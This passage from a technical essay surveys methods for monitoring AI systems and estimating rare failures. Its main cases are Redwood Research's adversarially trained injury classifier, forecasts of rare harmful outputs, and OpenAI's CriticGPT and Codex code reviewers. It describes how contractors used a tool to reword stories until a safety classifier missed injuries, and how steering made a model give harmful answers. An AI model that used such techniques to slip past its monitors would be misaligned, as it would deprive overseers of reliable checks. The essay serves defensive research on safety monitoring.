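| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% |
| Decision trees trained on earlier failures | 41% |

The rule for sudden jumps, the simplest kind of anomaly detector, caught fewer than half as many failures as the trees, which were trained on labelled failures. The gap between the trees and GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain because their confidence intervals overlap.

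A simple threshold on KL divergence caught 51% of the failures, but Zhao and colleagues left it out of the comparison. They had used a KL criterion to identify 38 of the 100 failures, so this monitor was partly applying the rule that had defined the failures. A developer who finds an agent's failures with a keyword search and then tests a keyword monitor on them would get a similarly inflated result.

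The trees flagged 41 of the 200 healthy runs (20.5%), so half of their 82 alarms were real. If one run in a hundred failed, rather than one in three as in this test set, about 2% of the alarms would be real. Even in the test set, stopping each run when it was flagged would have saved compute equal to 20 full runs among the failures but cut off the equivalent of 34 full runs of healthy training.

The warnings also came late. When the monitors were given a log that ended 2% of the planned run before the failure, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both had an AUROC of 0.73. When the log ended 10% of the planned run before the failure, the AUROC was 0.61 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.67 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

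### Unlabelled training sets without errors

Some researchers look for errors without labels by searching a language model's activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Canavan and colleagues tested this on solutions to school mathematics problems and varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%.

One method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), gives the model each solution twice, once ending with a word that affirms it and once with a word that denies it. It then looks for a direction in the activations along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores. Another method, based on principal component analysis (PCA), uses the direction along which the differences between the two versions' activations vary most.

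Both did significantly worse when every training solution was correct than when half were. A likely reason is the preparatory step that removes the effect of the added word. The methods subtract the average activation of all the affirmed versions from each affirmed version's activation, and do the same for the denied versions. If every solution is correct, every affirmed version is true and every denied version is false, so the subtraction can remove the information about truth along with the effect of the word.

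Both methods did at least as well when trained on only incorrect solutions as on the balanced set, which Canavan and colleagues found surprising. The explanation above is therefore incomplete, because it predicts that an all-incorrect set should do as much damage as an all-correct one. Unfortunately, a reliable agent's work resembles the all-correct set, which did hurt performance.

They tried a 99% mix on the command sequences from their other experiment, and the methods that learned from the training set all did poorly. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, such as whether one number is larger than another, did better. It ranked malicious sequences above safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87 in the larger language model, but only 0.67 in the smaller one. The share of safe commands could not affect this probe because it never trained on them. Labels from an easy, unrelated task can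 be more useful than a large unlabelled sample of the real one, at least when the underlying model is capable enough.

### Unusual actions and harmful actions

How well anomaly detection suits an agent's routine work depends on whether its failures look unusual. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an action x is a failure are

odds of failure = base odds × p(x | failure) / p(x | safe)

A detector trained on normal activity estimates only p(x | safe), or how common such an action is in safe work. Its ranking is right if failures are equally likely to take any form, but an agent's failures tend to cluster in a few kinds of action. Suppose that three of the five failures in the running example are deletions of directories:

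| What the monitor sees | Share of safe actions | Share of failures | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a directory | 1 in 100 | 3 in 5 | 2.9% |
| The agent uses an unfamiliar compression tool | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |
| The agent deletes a directory that it did not create | 1 in 2,000 | 3 in 5 | 37.5% |

The compression tool is a hundred times rarer than a deletion, so an anomaly detector would score it as much more anomalous, even though it is no riskier than the average action. The deletion is dangerous but looks normal. When the monitor's input also includes who created the directory, the same deletion becomes rarer in safe work and much more likely to be a failure.

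Han and colleagues tested a similar case with artificial anomalies in which each feature looked ordinary but the usual relationships between features were missing. A command that does not match its request fits this description. Most methods that used labels did worse on these anomalies than the best method without labels, which measures an example's distance from its nearest neighbours. Labels helped when the anomalies resembled one another, as they would if an agent kept making the same overbroad deletion, because a few examples then represented the rest.

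Repetition also makes a failure look more normal. When Han and colleagues included each anomaly six times, AUROC typically fell by 16% for methods without labels but hardly changed for methods that used them. A detector that is regularly retrained on an agent's recent activity could likewise start classifying a recurring failure as normal.

Wittkopp (2024), in *A Layered Architecture for Log Analysis in Complex IT Systems*, sorted anomalies in system logs into unusual values, unusual kinds of message, and ordinary messages in an unusual context. A wrongful deletion often belongs to the last group. To help a monitor recognise it, a developer could add several kinds of context:

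- the user's request, so that the monitor can judge how unusual the command is for that request rather than for the agent's work in general
- the state of the files, including who created them, when they last changed and whether a backup exists
- the agent's earlier steps, such as whether it looked inside the directory before deleting it

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a training run's recent behaviour is better evidence of trouble than its settings. Two GPT-5.6 models predicted failure barely better than chance when given only a run's settings or the first tenth of its log, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.56. Given the latest tenth, they reached 0.73 to 0.74. In an analysis of 90 alarms, 77% of the false alarms cited the run's settings, compared with 50% of the correct early ones. Unusual settings were often new but harmless.

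Giving a monitor more context can increase false alarms, because almost every combination of request, files and earlier steps is new when described in enough detail. A detector that treats each new combination as an anomaly would flag most of the agent's work. To avoid this, it needs either a great deal of normal data or a pretrained model that can already separate trivial differences from important ones. Sometimes the record doesn't contain the deciding fact at all. For example, a user may want to keep a scratch directory that the agent created, but never have told the agent.

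## Redwood Research's injury filter, trained on adversarial examples

Anomaly detection is a way to cope with having few examples of failure, while adversarial data collection has people or programs search for more.

### Learning with catastrophes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for this in 2016 under the name "learning with catastrophes". He defined a catastrophe as something so bad that nobody would accept it even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up in a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. Ordinary training can't rule out such mistakes, because a system that makes none in training may still make one later.

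Christiano assumed that developers have a judge who can look at a record of what a system observed and did, and decide whether it was catastrophic. The judge might be a human expert, too slow and expensive to check every action in use. But during training the judge can also assess invented situations, so nobody has to wait for a real catastrophe in order to learn from one. In principle, a developer could then proceed as follows:

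1. Run the system in every possible situation.
2. If the judge finds a catastrophe, add that record to the training data with a penalty, retrain, and go back to step 1.
3. Put the system into use once no situation produces a catastrophe.

Nobody can test a system in every situation, so Christiano suggested using an adversary to find situations where the system fails. The system's safety then depends on how thoroughly the adversary searches.

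The argument also assumes that the system can avoid catastrophe in every situation. That is false if the judge looks only at outcomes, since some disasters happen whatever the system does. So the judge has to decide whether the system made a terrible decision given what it knew. Christiano expected a human judge to fail at this for very capable AI, because its harmful actions might look harmless, and proposed giving the judge AI assistance.

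It is often easy to judge whether a monitor of coding agents has made a mistake. A developer can invent a request, a set of files and a harmful deletion, and see whether the monitor approves the deletion. It is harder to think of harmful deletions that the monitor would approve.

### The story-completion task

Christiano also proposed the project that became the best-known test of this idea on a language task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried it out, and Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model read three sentences of a fan fiction story and wrote a fourth. The researchers used a fourth sentence in which someone was injured as a stand-in for a catastrophe. They counted illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut as an injury.

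The monitor was a classifier with 304 million parameters that scored each sentence the story model generated. If the score exceeded the threshold, the system discarded the sentence and sampled another, a procedure called rejection sampling. After 100 rejected sentences, the system stopped and output nothing.

The researchers started with 166,210 labelled examples, each a three-sentence prompt and a completion. In ordinary samples from the story model, about 2.4% of completions were injurious. To get more, they searched the stories for passages likely to lead to injury, such as those with the word "sliced" near a word for a weapon and no mention of food. This raised the injurious share to 10%. They then repeated injurious examples up to five times in training, which would bring the share to about 36% if every one appeared five times. The researchers counted an example as injurious when a labeller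 was unsure.

The repetition seemed to help in a preliminary experiment, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Repeating the adversarial examples a further three to five times had almost no effect. The researchers also tried their own loss functions, because cross-entropy rewards raising an injurious example's score from 1% to 2% as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, and only the first increase matters when the threshold is 2%. The resulting classifiers behaved much like the ones trained with cross-entropy.

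### Three rounds of adversarial examples

The researchers then collected three kinds of adversarial example, and retrained the classifier after each:

| Round | Training examples | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with a tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the manual round, contractors typed stories into a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a story if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it contained an injury. Labellers judged that fewer than half of these submissions contained one. Many must therefore have been borderline.

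For the paraphrases, GPT-3 rewrote the handwritten stories with new names and details. The researchers kept only the versions that the classifier accepted and had people label them. The classifier had been right about four in five, which were not injurious. These harmless versions may still have been useful, since Karne's classifier learned to flag indirect wording when only the harmful examples used it.

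In the tool-assisted round, contractors started with a story that described an injury and edited it until the classifier's score dropped. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The contractor could then pick one that fooled the classifier but left the injury in place.

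The researchers had less success with automated attackers. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write stories on which two classifiers disagreed, but the stories lacked variety, and the error was often a false alarm rather than a miss. They also objected in principle that a model that could identify injurious stories better than the classifier would itself make a better classifier. In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan replied that an automated attacker could still help because people would label its output, adding new information. Ziegler largely agreed and said the technique might be a good way to find examples worth labelling, but he doubted that an attacker built from the same base model could reliably produce failures without much more data.

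### How much harder the filter became to fool

To measure progress, contractors attacked the original classifier and the one trained on all three rounds. The table gives the average time they needed to find an injurious story that the classifier accepted, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
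| After all three rounds | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors took to find an input the classifier got wrong, with or without the tool. But a contractor without the tool still took less than an hour to find one.

Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the stories that had fooled the others. The final classifier caught most of the stories that had fooled earlier classifiers. Most stories that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so training had fixed some weaknesses without introducing many new ones.

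The final classifier's remaining failures seemed milder. A researcher rated ten stories per classifier for how serious and obvious the injury was, without knowing which classifier each story had fooled. In the worst story that fooled the original classifier, a character was revealed to have lost a hand. In the worst that fooled the final one, a character met her father in the afterlife, which only implied that he had died. Ten stories per classifier and one rater are weak evidence, however, and when the researchers attacked the final classifier themselves, they found stories with direct and severe injuries that it missed.

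### Why a 25% false alarm rate was acceptable

On ordinary data, the results were much the same before and after adversarial training. The test set contained 100,033 new completions, of which 2,447 were injurious:

| Training data | Threshold | Missed injuries | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | 0.17% | 2 | 25.5% |
| Plus handwritten examples | 0.21% | 3 | 27.0% |
| Plus paraphrases | 0.17% | 2 | 27.8% |
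| Plus tool-assisted rewrites | 0.18% | 2 | 24.5% |

The miss rate below 0.15% comes from using thresholds of around 0.002. At such a threshold, the final classifier caught 2,445 injurious completions but also rejected about 23,900 harmless ones, so only 9% of the completions it rejected were injurious.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers asked contractors to compare the quality of completions from the filtered and unfiltered systems. They picked the lowest threshold at which the filtered completions would still win at least 48% of comparisons, allowing for sampling error. In a direct test, the final system's completions won 49.4%, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

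Rejecting a quarter of harmless sentences did little damage because the system only had to try again after a false alarm. No person had to review the alarm, and a story can continue in many about equally good ways. A very low threshold was therefore justified, since a false alarm did much less harm than a missed injury.

This false-alarm rate is too high for most monitors. At the same rates, a monitor of 10,000 agent actions would raise about 2,450 false alarms to catch five failures. If false alarms were independent, an agent would have a 0.3% chance of completing 20 harmless steps without one. Having the agent try again may not help, because a task often has only a few correct next steps. Ziegler told Filan that he expected strict thresholds to hurt performance more on tasks that require steering towards a particular result.

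Repeated attempts also give the monitor more chances to miss something. If the filter accepts only one in ten completions for a violent scene, the system will draw an average of about ten before it accepts one, and any of them could contain an injury that the filter misses. To estimate how often the whole system fails, Ziegler and colleagues therefore weighted each prompt by one divided by the share of its completions that the filter accepts. The estimated rate was 3.0 injuries per 100,000 accepted completions before adversarial training and 2.2 after.

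### Too few misses to compare

The drop from 3.0 to 2.2 is not evidence of improvement, because the 95% confidence intervals, 0 to 7.0 and 0 to 5.6, overlap. Ziegler and colleagues warned that even these intervals are probably too narrow, since the sample may have left out a few misses with large weights.

The original filter missed two of 2,447 injuries, so its true miss rate could be from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Adversarial training might have halved or doubled that rate without the test detecting the change. Even a perfect filter would have caught only two more injuries than the original. If two equally good filters disagree on two injuries, there is a one in four chance that both disagreements favour a particular filter.

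A test using separate samples for each filter would have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the miss rate if the original filter made about 50 misses. At two misses per 100,033 completions, that would require labelling about 2.5 million completions for each filter. The labels would also have to be extremely accurate. In the actual test, the two labellers disagreed on 391 completions, and a third person settled each case. One or two wrong decisions in those cases could change the number of misses by as much as the difference between the filters.

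A higher threshold produces more misses, which allows a better comparison. The researchers compared the classifiers at 20 thresholds up to 0.1 and saw no meaningful difference. This suggests adversarial training had no large effect, good or bad, on ordinary data, at least at thresholds with enough misses to compare.

Searching for misses is also attractive because the original filter made so few. Someone would have to label over 30,000 accepted completions to find one by chance, which the team estimated would cost about $10,000. With the tool, a contractor found one in 13 minutes, for about $8. But the misses that contractors constructed were not a sample of the misses that occur by chance, and training on the constructed ones did not measurably reduce the number that occur by chance.

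### The team's later assessment

Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing compared to what we originally hoped for". Redwood had wanted a filter that, as far as anyone could tell, let through no injuries. The team later said its first public account had been too positive, and published further tests.

The classifier had barely learned from the adversarial examples. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites, although labellers had called about two thirds of them injurious. Its resistance to attack depended on the very low threshold. A researcher who used the tool for about 40 minutes produced a story in which a character's eyes explode and he dies at once. The classifier scored it at 0.10%, low enough to pass.

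The team thought several of its choices had contributed:

- It had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury, which rewarded borderline cases. The classifier therefore trained on few of the blatant injuries that mattered most.
- It had updated the classifier only once while collecting tool-assisted examples, so contractors could reuse the same simple tricks. More frequent updates would have forced them to find new ones.
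- The classifier was small, and a few thousand examples may not have been enough to teach it the many ways a story can imply an injury.

The team also suspected the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks. If so, the doubling in attack time overstates how much the classifier improved at recognising injuries.

Ziegler proposed keeping the definition of a catastrophe narrow and training the monitor to reject a wider set of cases around it, so that a borderline error would fall inside a safety margin. Redwood had no such margin because its labels counted ambiguous injuries as full failures in both training and testing. For a coding agent, the catastrophe might be losing data that has no backup, and the monitor would be trained to flag any deletion of files the agent did not create.

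These shortcomings also limit how far the project's results generalize to adversarial training as a whole. A larger model, better incentives and more rounds might have produced a much stronger filter.

### Side effects on other data

Training on adversarial examples can make a model worse on other inputs. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this by randomly assigning 741 crowdworkers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages either with a live model or without one. Those with a model earned a bonus for each question it answered wrongly. Because the assignment was random, differences between the datasets come from the collection method rather than the people.

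The researchers built three training sets of equal size. One contained only questions that had fooled the model, another a random selection of questions from the workers who were trying to fool it, and the last contained standard questions. The table shows how often BERT gave exactly the right answer after training on each:

| Training questions | Adversarial test | Biomedical questions | Wikipedia questions (SQuAD) | Trivia |
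|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled the model | 11.0% | 23.5% | 42.6% | 16.1% |
| Random, from workers trying to fool it | 12.4% | 30.3% | 51.9% | 24.7% |
| Standard | 9.1% | 35.1% | 56.4% | 28.6% |

Training on adversarial questions helped a little on an adversarial test from an earlier study, whose questions were written to fool another model. But on nine of 12 other datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on standard questions than after training on adversarial ones. Discarding the questions that failed to fool the model made performance worse, so a developer who keeps only successful attacks may be losing useful data.

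Kaushik and colleagues traced part of the problem to incentives. Workers learned which questions the model answered easily, such as those about dates and people, and stopped writing them. In one dataset they wrote more questions that required arithmetic instead. People paid to fool a monitor could also concentrate on one weakness and neglect other kinds of failure.

Adding the adversarial questions to 23,100 existing ones reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. Training on the mixture with successful attacks gave a score of 47.6% on SQuAD, compared with 57.0% for the mixture with standard questions. Redwood's adversarial examples made up only about 11% of its training data, which may be why performance on ordinary stories held steady.

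The number of rounds also matters. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, pointed out that Kaushik's study had only one. They ran 20, training a model to judge whether a sentence follows from a paragraph and retraining it after each round. Experts wrote the test questions without trying to fool any model.

Standard data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, but its benefit then levelled off while adversarial data kept helping. After 20 rounds, the model trained on adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data. Adversarial data collected against the same model for all 20 rounds also beat standard data, but by less. The adversarial examples became harder and more varied over time, as workers ran out of easy tricks.

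This supports the Redwood team's view that it should have updated its classifier more often. But Wallace and colleagues used only ten paragraphs, so 20 rounds could cover much of what there was to learn from them. A coding agent's work is far more varied. The Wallace test set was also balanced between the two labels, whereas failures are rare in the work a monitor checks.

Newer work on safety classifiers suggests that repeated updates can work. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports on a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier updated six times to handle new attacks on a production system. Each update retrained the base model on all the data collected so far. The classifier kept its performance on earlier attacks and on six general safety benchmarks, and scored between 92 and 97 out of 100 on three published attack methods that were not in its training data. Steady scores on safety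 benchmarks do not establish the false alarm rate on everyday traffic.

Other classifiers have generalised badly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares accuracy on 1,300 public prompts and 145 prompts written for the study. Nemotron-Safety-8B's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 24.1% on the new prompts, while the most consistent model lost only 6.5 points. The paper attributes the pattern to overfitting to public benchmarks, possibly because the prompts had leaked into training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, but a developer still needs new attacks to test whether a monitor generalises beyond the old ones.

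### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Random sampling, unlike searching for failures, shows how often they occur in normal use. But by the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million sampled outputs with no failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such rates by extrapolation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that usually produces a harmless answer can occasionally produce a harmful one. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. Even if every answer in a test is harmless, some requests may have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and others one in a billion, and that difference is informative.

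The method looks at how quickly the probability rises among the riskiest requests. If p is the elicitation probability at the top 1/n of requests, it assumes that

−ln(p) = C × n^(−k)

for large n, where C and k are constants. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect this pattern in many cases. Jones and colleagues fit the constants to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

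Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a reduction of a third in size, and the formula repeats that reduction with every tenfold increase in n:

| Riskiest requests | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
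| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests might have seen no harmful answers, yet could expect the next million requests to include one that produces a harmful answer about 6.5% of the time. Small risks also add up. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

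Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the requests rather than the riskiest ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten.

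A tenfold error is large for a developer who has to decide whether a failure will happen once a year or once a month. The forecasts also depend on just ten values, which vary between test sets, and they assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones, which is false if attackers change their methods.

Measuring a probability of one in a million by repeated sampling takes millions of answers. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed directly from the model's word probabilities. This leaves out every other way of writing the same harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the forecasts were still fairly accurate, and correctly predicted three times out of four whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

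### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, offer a cheaper way to measure the chance of any harmful answer to a given request. They make a less safe version of the model by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, and sample from that version. They then correct for the change by importance sampling, which uses the same ratio as importance weighting. Each harmful answer counts as

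probability under the original model / probability under the steered model

and the estimate is the total divided by the number of answers sampled.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the steered model gives one once in five. With 500 samples from the original model, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. With 500 from the steered model, about 100 will be harmful. Their average weight is 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so their weights add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate.

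In tests on open-weight models, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Such estimates are needed because testing each request once can miss harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once using its most likely words, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when it generated 10,000 random samples for each.

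Comparing the estimates with ordinary sampling can only confirm rates high enough to measure with 10,000 samples. Some estimates are far lower, down to five in a trillion, and nobody could check those by sampling. Rewording a request can also change its estimate greatly. For Phi-4, paraphrasing one question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated harm probability from about one in a million to 19%. Angell and colleagues therefore combined their estimates with extreme value theory. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrased requests, they predicted the worst risks among the other 70% fairly accurately. Both portions contained paraphrases of the same harmful questions, so the test does not show how well the method would work on ordinary traffic.

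The method needs access to the model's internals, and its estimates are affected by errors in the automatic judge that labels answers as harmful or harmless. If the judge wrongly labels one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, the estimate will be close to 0.1% even when the true rate is 0.001%.

Both methods estimate how often a model produces harm, not how often a monitor misses it. To estimate misses, a developer could count an output only if it is harmful and the monitor approves it. This would work only if the steered model produced the kinds of failure that the monitor overlooks. If steering mostly led an agent to delete whole disks, and the monitor caught every case, the estimated miss rate could be close to zero even though the monitor still approved subtler deletions.

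## OpenAI's code critics, trained on inserted bugs

Redwood's contractors often thought they had written an injury into a story when the labellers saw none. OpenAI avoided this kind of disagreement in 2024, when it trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in computer code. It paid contractors to put bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe them, so the critic had a known bug to find.

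OpenAI wanted to use the critic in training ChatGPT. ChatGPT learns partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its mistakes become subtler and harder for these people to spot.

### How contractors inserted the bugs

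*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. After editing an answer, the contractor explained the bug as if they had found it in a code review. In one example, the original code made n separate lists, and the contractor changed it to make n references to a single list, so that editing one would edit them all.

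The bugs were also meant to be hard to find. Contractors ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this strictly, but the bugs became noticeably subtler. Over several months of collecting bugs, OpenAI updated the critic twice, hardly more often than Redwood updated its classifier.

Training on ordinary answers instead of ones with inserted bugs would have taught OpenAI's critics less, because many ordinary answers contain no serious bug. Contractors also find it hard to notice what a critique has missed. When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques, they often disagreed about which was better, but they agreed more when they had a description of a known bug.

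McAleese and colleagues trained some critics on unmodified answers alone. Those critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, according to automated ratings by GPT-4. The researchers suspected that the noisier comparisons were the cause. But unmodified answers also contain fewer serious bugs, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

### Training and search

The training had five steps:

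1. Generate several critiques of each answer.
2. Have a contractor rate each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed anything else serious, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it was overall.
3. Train a reward model to predict the overall ranking.
4. Use reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.
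5. When the critic is in use, search over many possible critiques and keep the best.

Most training answers contained an inserted bug, so failures were far more common in training than in ChatGPT's ordinary work. That could have taught the critic to find fault with everything. The ratings worked against this, because OpenAI told contractors to prefer accurate, concise critiques without nitpicks.

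The search step controls how many problems the critic reports. A critique consists of quotations from the code, each with a comment. The search forces the critic to start further quotations, which produces longer critiques, and then picks the one with the highest value of

reward model score + length modifier × number of quotations

from 28 samples. Suppose one critique makes two comments and has a reward score of 1.0, while another makes five and scores 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1 the short critique wins, by 1.2 to 0.9. With a modifier of 0.3 the long one wins, by 1.9 to 1.6. Raising the modifier therefore works much like lowering a threshold. The critic finds more real bugs and invents more false ones, and nobody has to retrain it. At the setting the researchers normally used, it made about four comments per answer.

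### Results on inserted and natural bugs

The human reviewers in the comparison came from the pool of contractors who trained ChatGPT. Their median self-reported experience with Python was five years. They could run the code and took about 50 minutes per critique. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. Other contractors, who did not know the source of each critique, preferred CriticGPT's to the human one more than 80% of the time.

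The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers to which an earlier rater had given a low score while pointing out a clear problem. CriticGPT's lead over people was smaller here:

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

Each figure has a standard error of two to three points. The figures are preference rates, not detection rates, and a contractor may prefer a critique because it is shorter or clearer.

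On both kinds of bug, models invented problems and raised nitpicks much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still called the absolute rate "quite high". People who edited CriticGPT's critiques had a rate between those of CriticGPT and people working alone. They often deleted comments and seldom added any, so they removed some false alarms but did little about bugs the critic had missed.

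One experiment came closer to a search for rare failures. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second person rating "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

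So about a quarter of the critic's alarms led to a serious problem that the first rater had missed. Some of those problems may not be real, since OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading about an invented problem.

McAleese and colleagues also trained plain classifiers to detect whether a contractor had tampered with a piece of code. Critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. This suggests that a monitor that describes the fault can catch some failures missed by one that only outputs a score. But the critics did not significantly help people choose between right and wrong solutions to hard programming-competition problems.

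### What inserted bugs leave out

Before the search step was added, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was greater on inserted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. It could even be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs. A drawback of using synthetic failures was that the contractors' choice of bugs determined which comments earned a reward, so a correct comment about another kind of error might have earned little.

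The training carried over to natural bugs to some extent. ChatGPT had received much more training than CriticGPT, so the researchers also made a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount. CriticGPT beat that version on natural bugs in both precision and recall, even without the search.

Neither test set is a fair sample of the bugs a critic would encounter. The inserted bugs were more severe than the natural ones and harder to find, partly because a person had already caught each natural bug. Both sets also left out bugs that every rater had missed.

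In other studies, synthetic bugs have been easier to catch than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 language models as reviewers of hardware designs and compared real bugs written by language models with mechanical changes such as a swapped operator. On the same designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 mechanical ones. They rejected correct code about 22% of the time in both tests. At that rate, fewer than one in five rejections would be correct if 5% of designs were faulty.

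*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a far larger gap for ordinary software, with an F1 of 0.847 on synthetic bugs and 0.066 on real ones. The synthetic changes had a median length of five lines, and each contained a single bug of a familiar kind. The reviewers did much worse on large changes in general, so size may account for part of the gap.

OpenAI's inserted bugs were harder to catch than natural ones because people designed them to get past a critic. Simpler synthetic bugs, such as a swapped operator, are easy to see. But a synthetic failure that is hard to catch may still not be typical of natural ones. *RXSynth* (2026), which describes a collection of synthetic Java bugs, cites work by Alrashedy and colleagues in which a smaller set of synthetic bugs, chosen to resemble real ones, could train a detector better than a larger unfiltered set. In one of their settings, using the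 full synthetic set reduced performance. A developer who inserts failures into an agent's work would therefore benefit from collecting natural failures first, using some as a guide for the synthetic ones and keeping the rest to measure the miss rate.

### The Codex reviewer

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code that fitted in a single answer. By December 2025, OpenAI was running a reviewer on all its own pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe how they trained this reviewer as part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025). The reviewer can read the whole repository and run code. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and tools, it found more of these problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training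 it specifically for review improved it further.

They chose to accept somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. A comment should appear only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose it takes a developer 10 minutes to check a comment, and a wrong comment does a further 20 minutes' worth of damage, for example by leading to an unnecessary change. The values below are in minutes:

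| Possible comment | Chance it is correct | Cost saved if correct | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bug | 50% | 120 | +40 |
| Doubtful bug | 20% | 120 | −2 |
| Typo in a personal notebook | 100% | 5 | −5 |
| Doubtful bug that could destroy data | 5% | 6,000 | +271 |

The comment is worth showing when

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

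which is about 21% for the ordinary bugs in the table and 0.5% for the one that could destroy data. If checking cost nothing, this would be the same as the earlier cost rule for thresholds. The cost of checking applies to correct comments too, which is why a comment about a typo can be certain to be right and still not be worth making.

Like the earlier rule, this one can justify alarms that are mostly false, so it does not in itself favour precision. Trębacz and colleagues favour precision because people stop using a noisy tool. If a reviewer catches 80% of bugs but developers read only half of its comments, they learn of 40% of the bugs. If another reviewer catches 60% and they read 90% of its comments, they learn of 54%. A designer could include this effect in the harm assigned to a false alarm, but it is hard to estimate because it depends on how many false alarms a developer has already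 seen.

The right balance also varies between projects, so users can instruct the reviewer to report only critical problems or as many findings as possible.

### Counting code changes

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests by people. By October 2025, the reviewer was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

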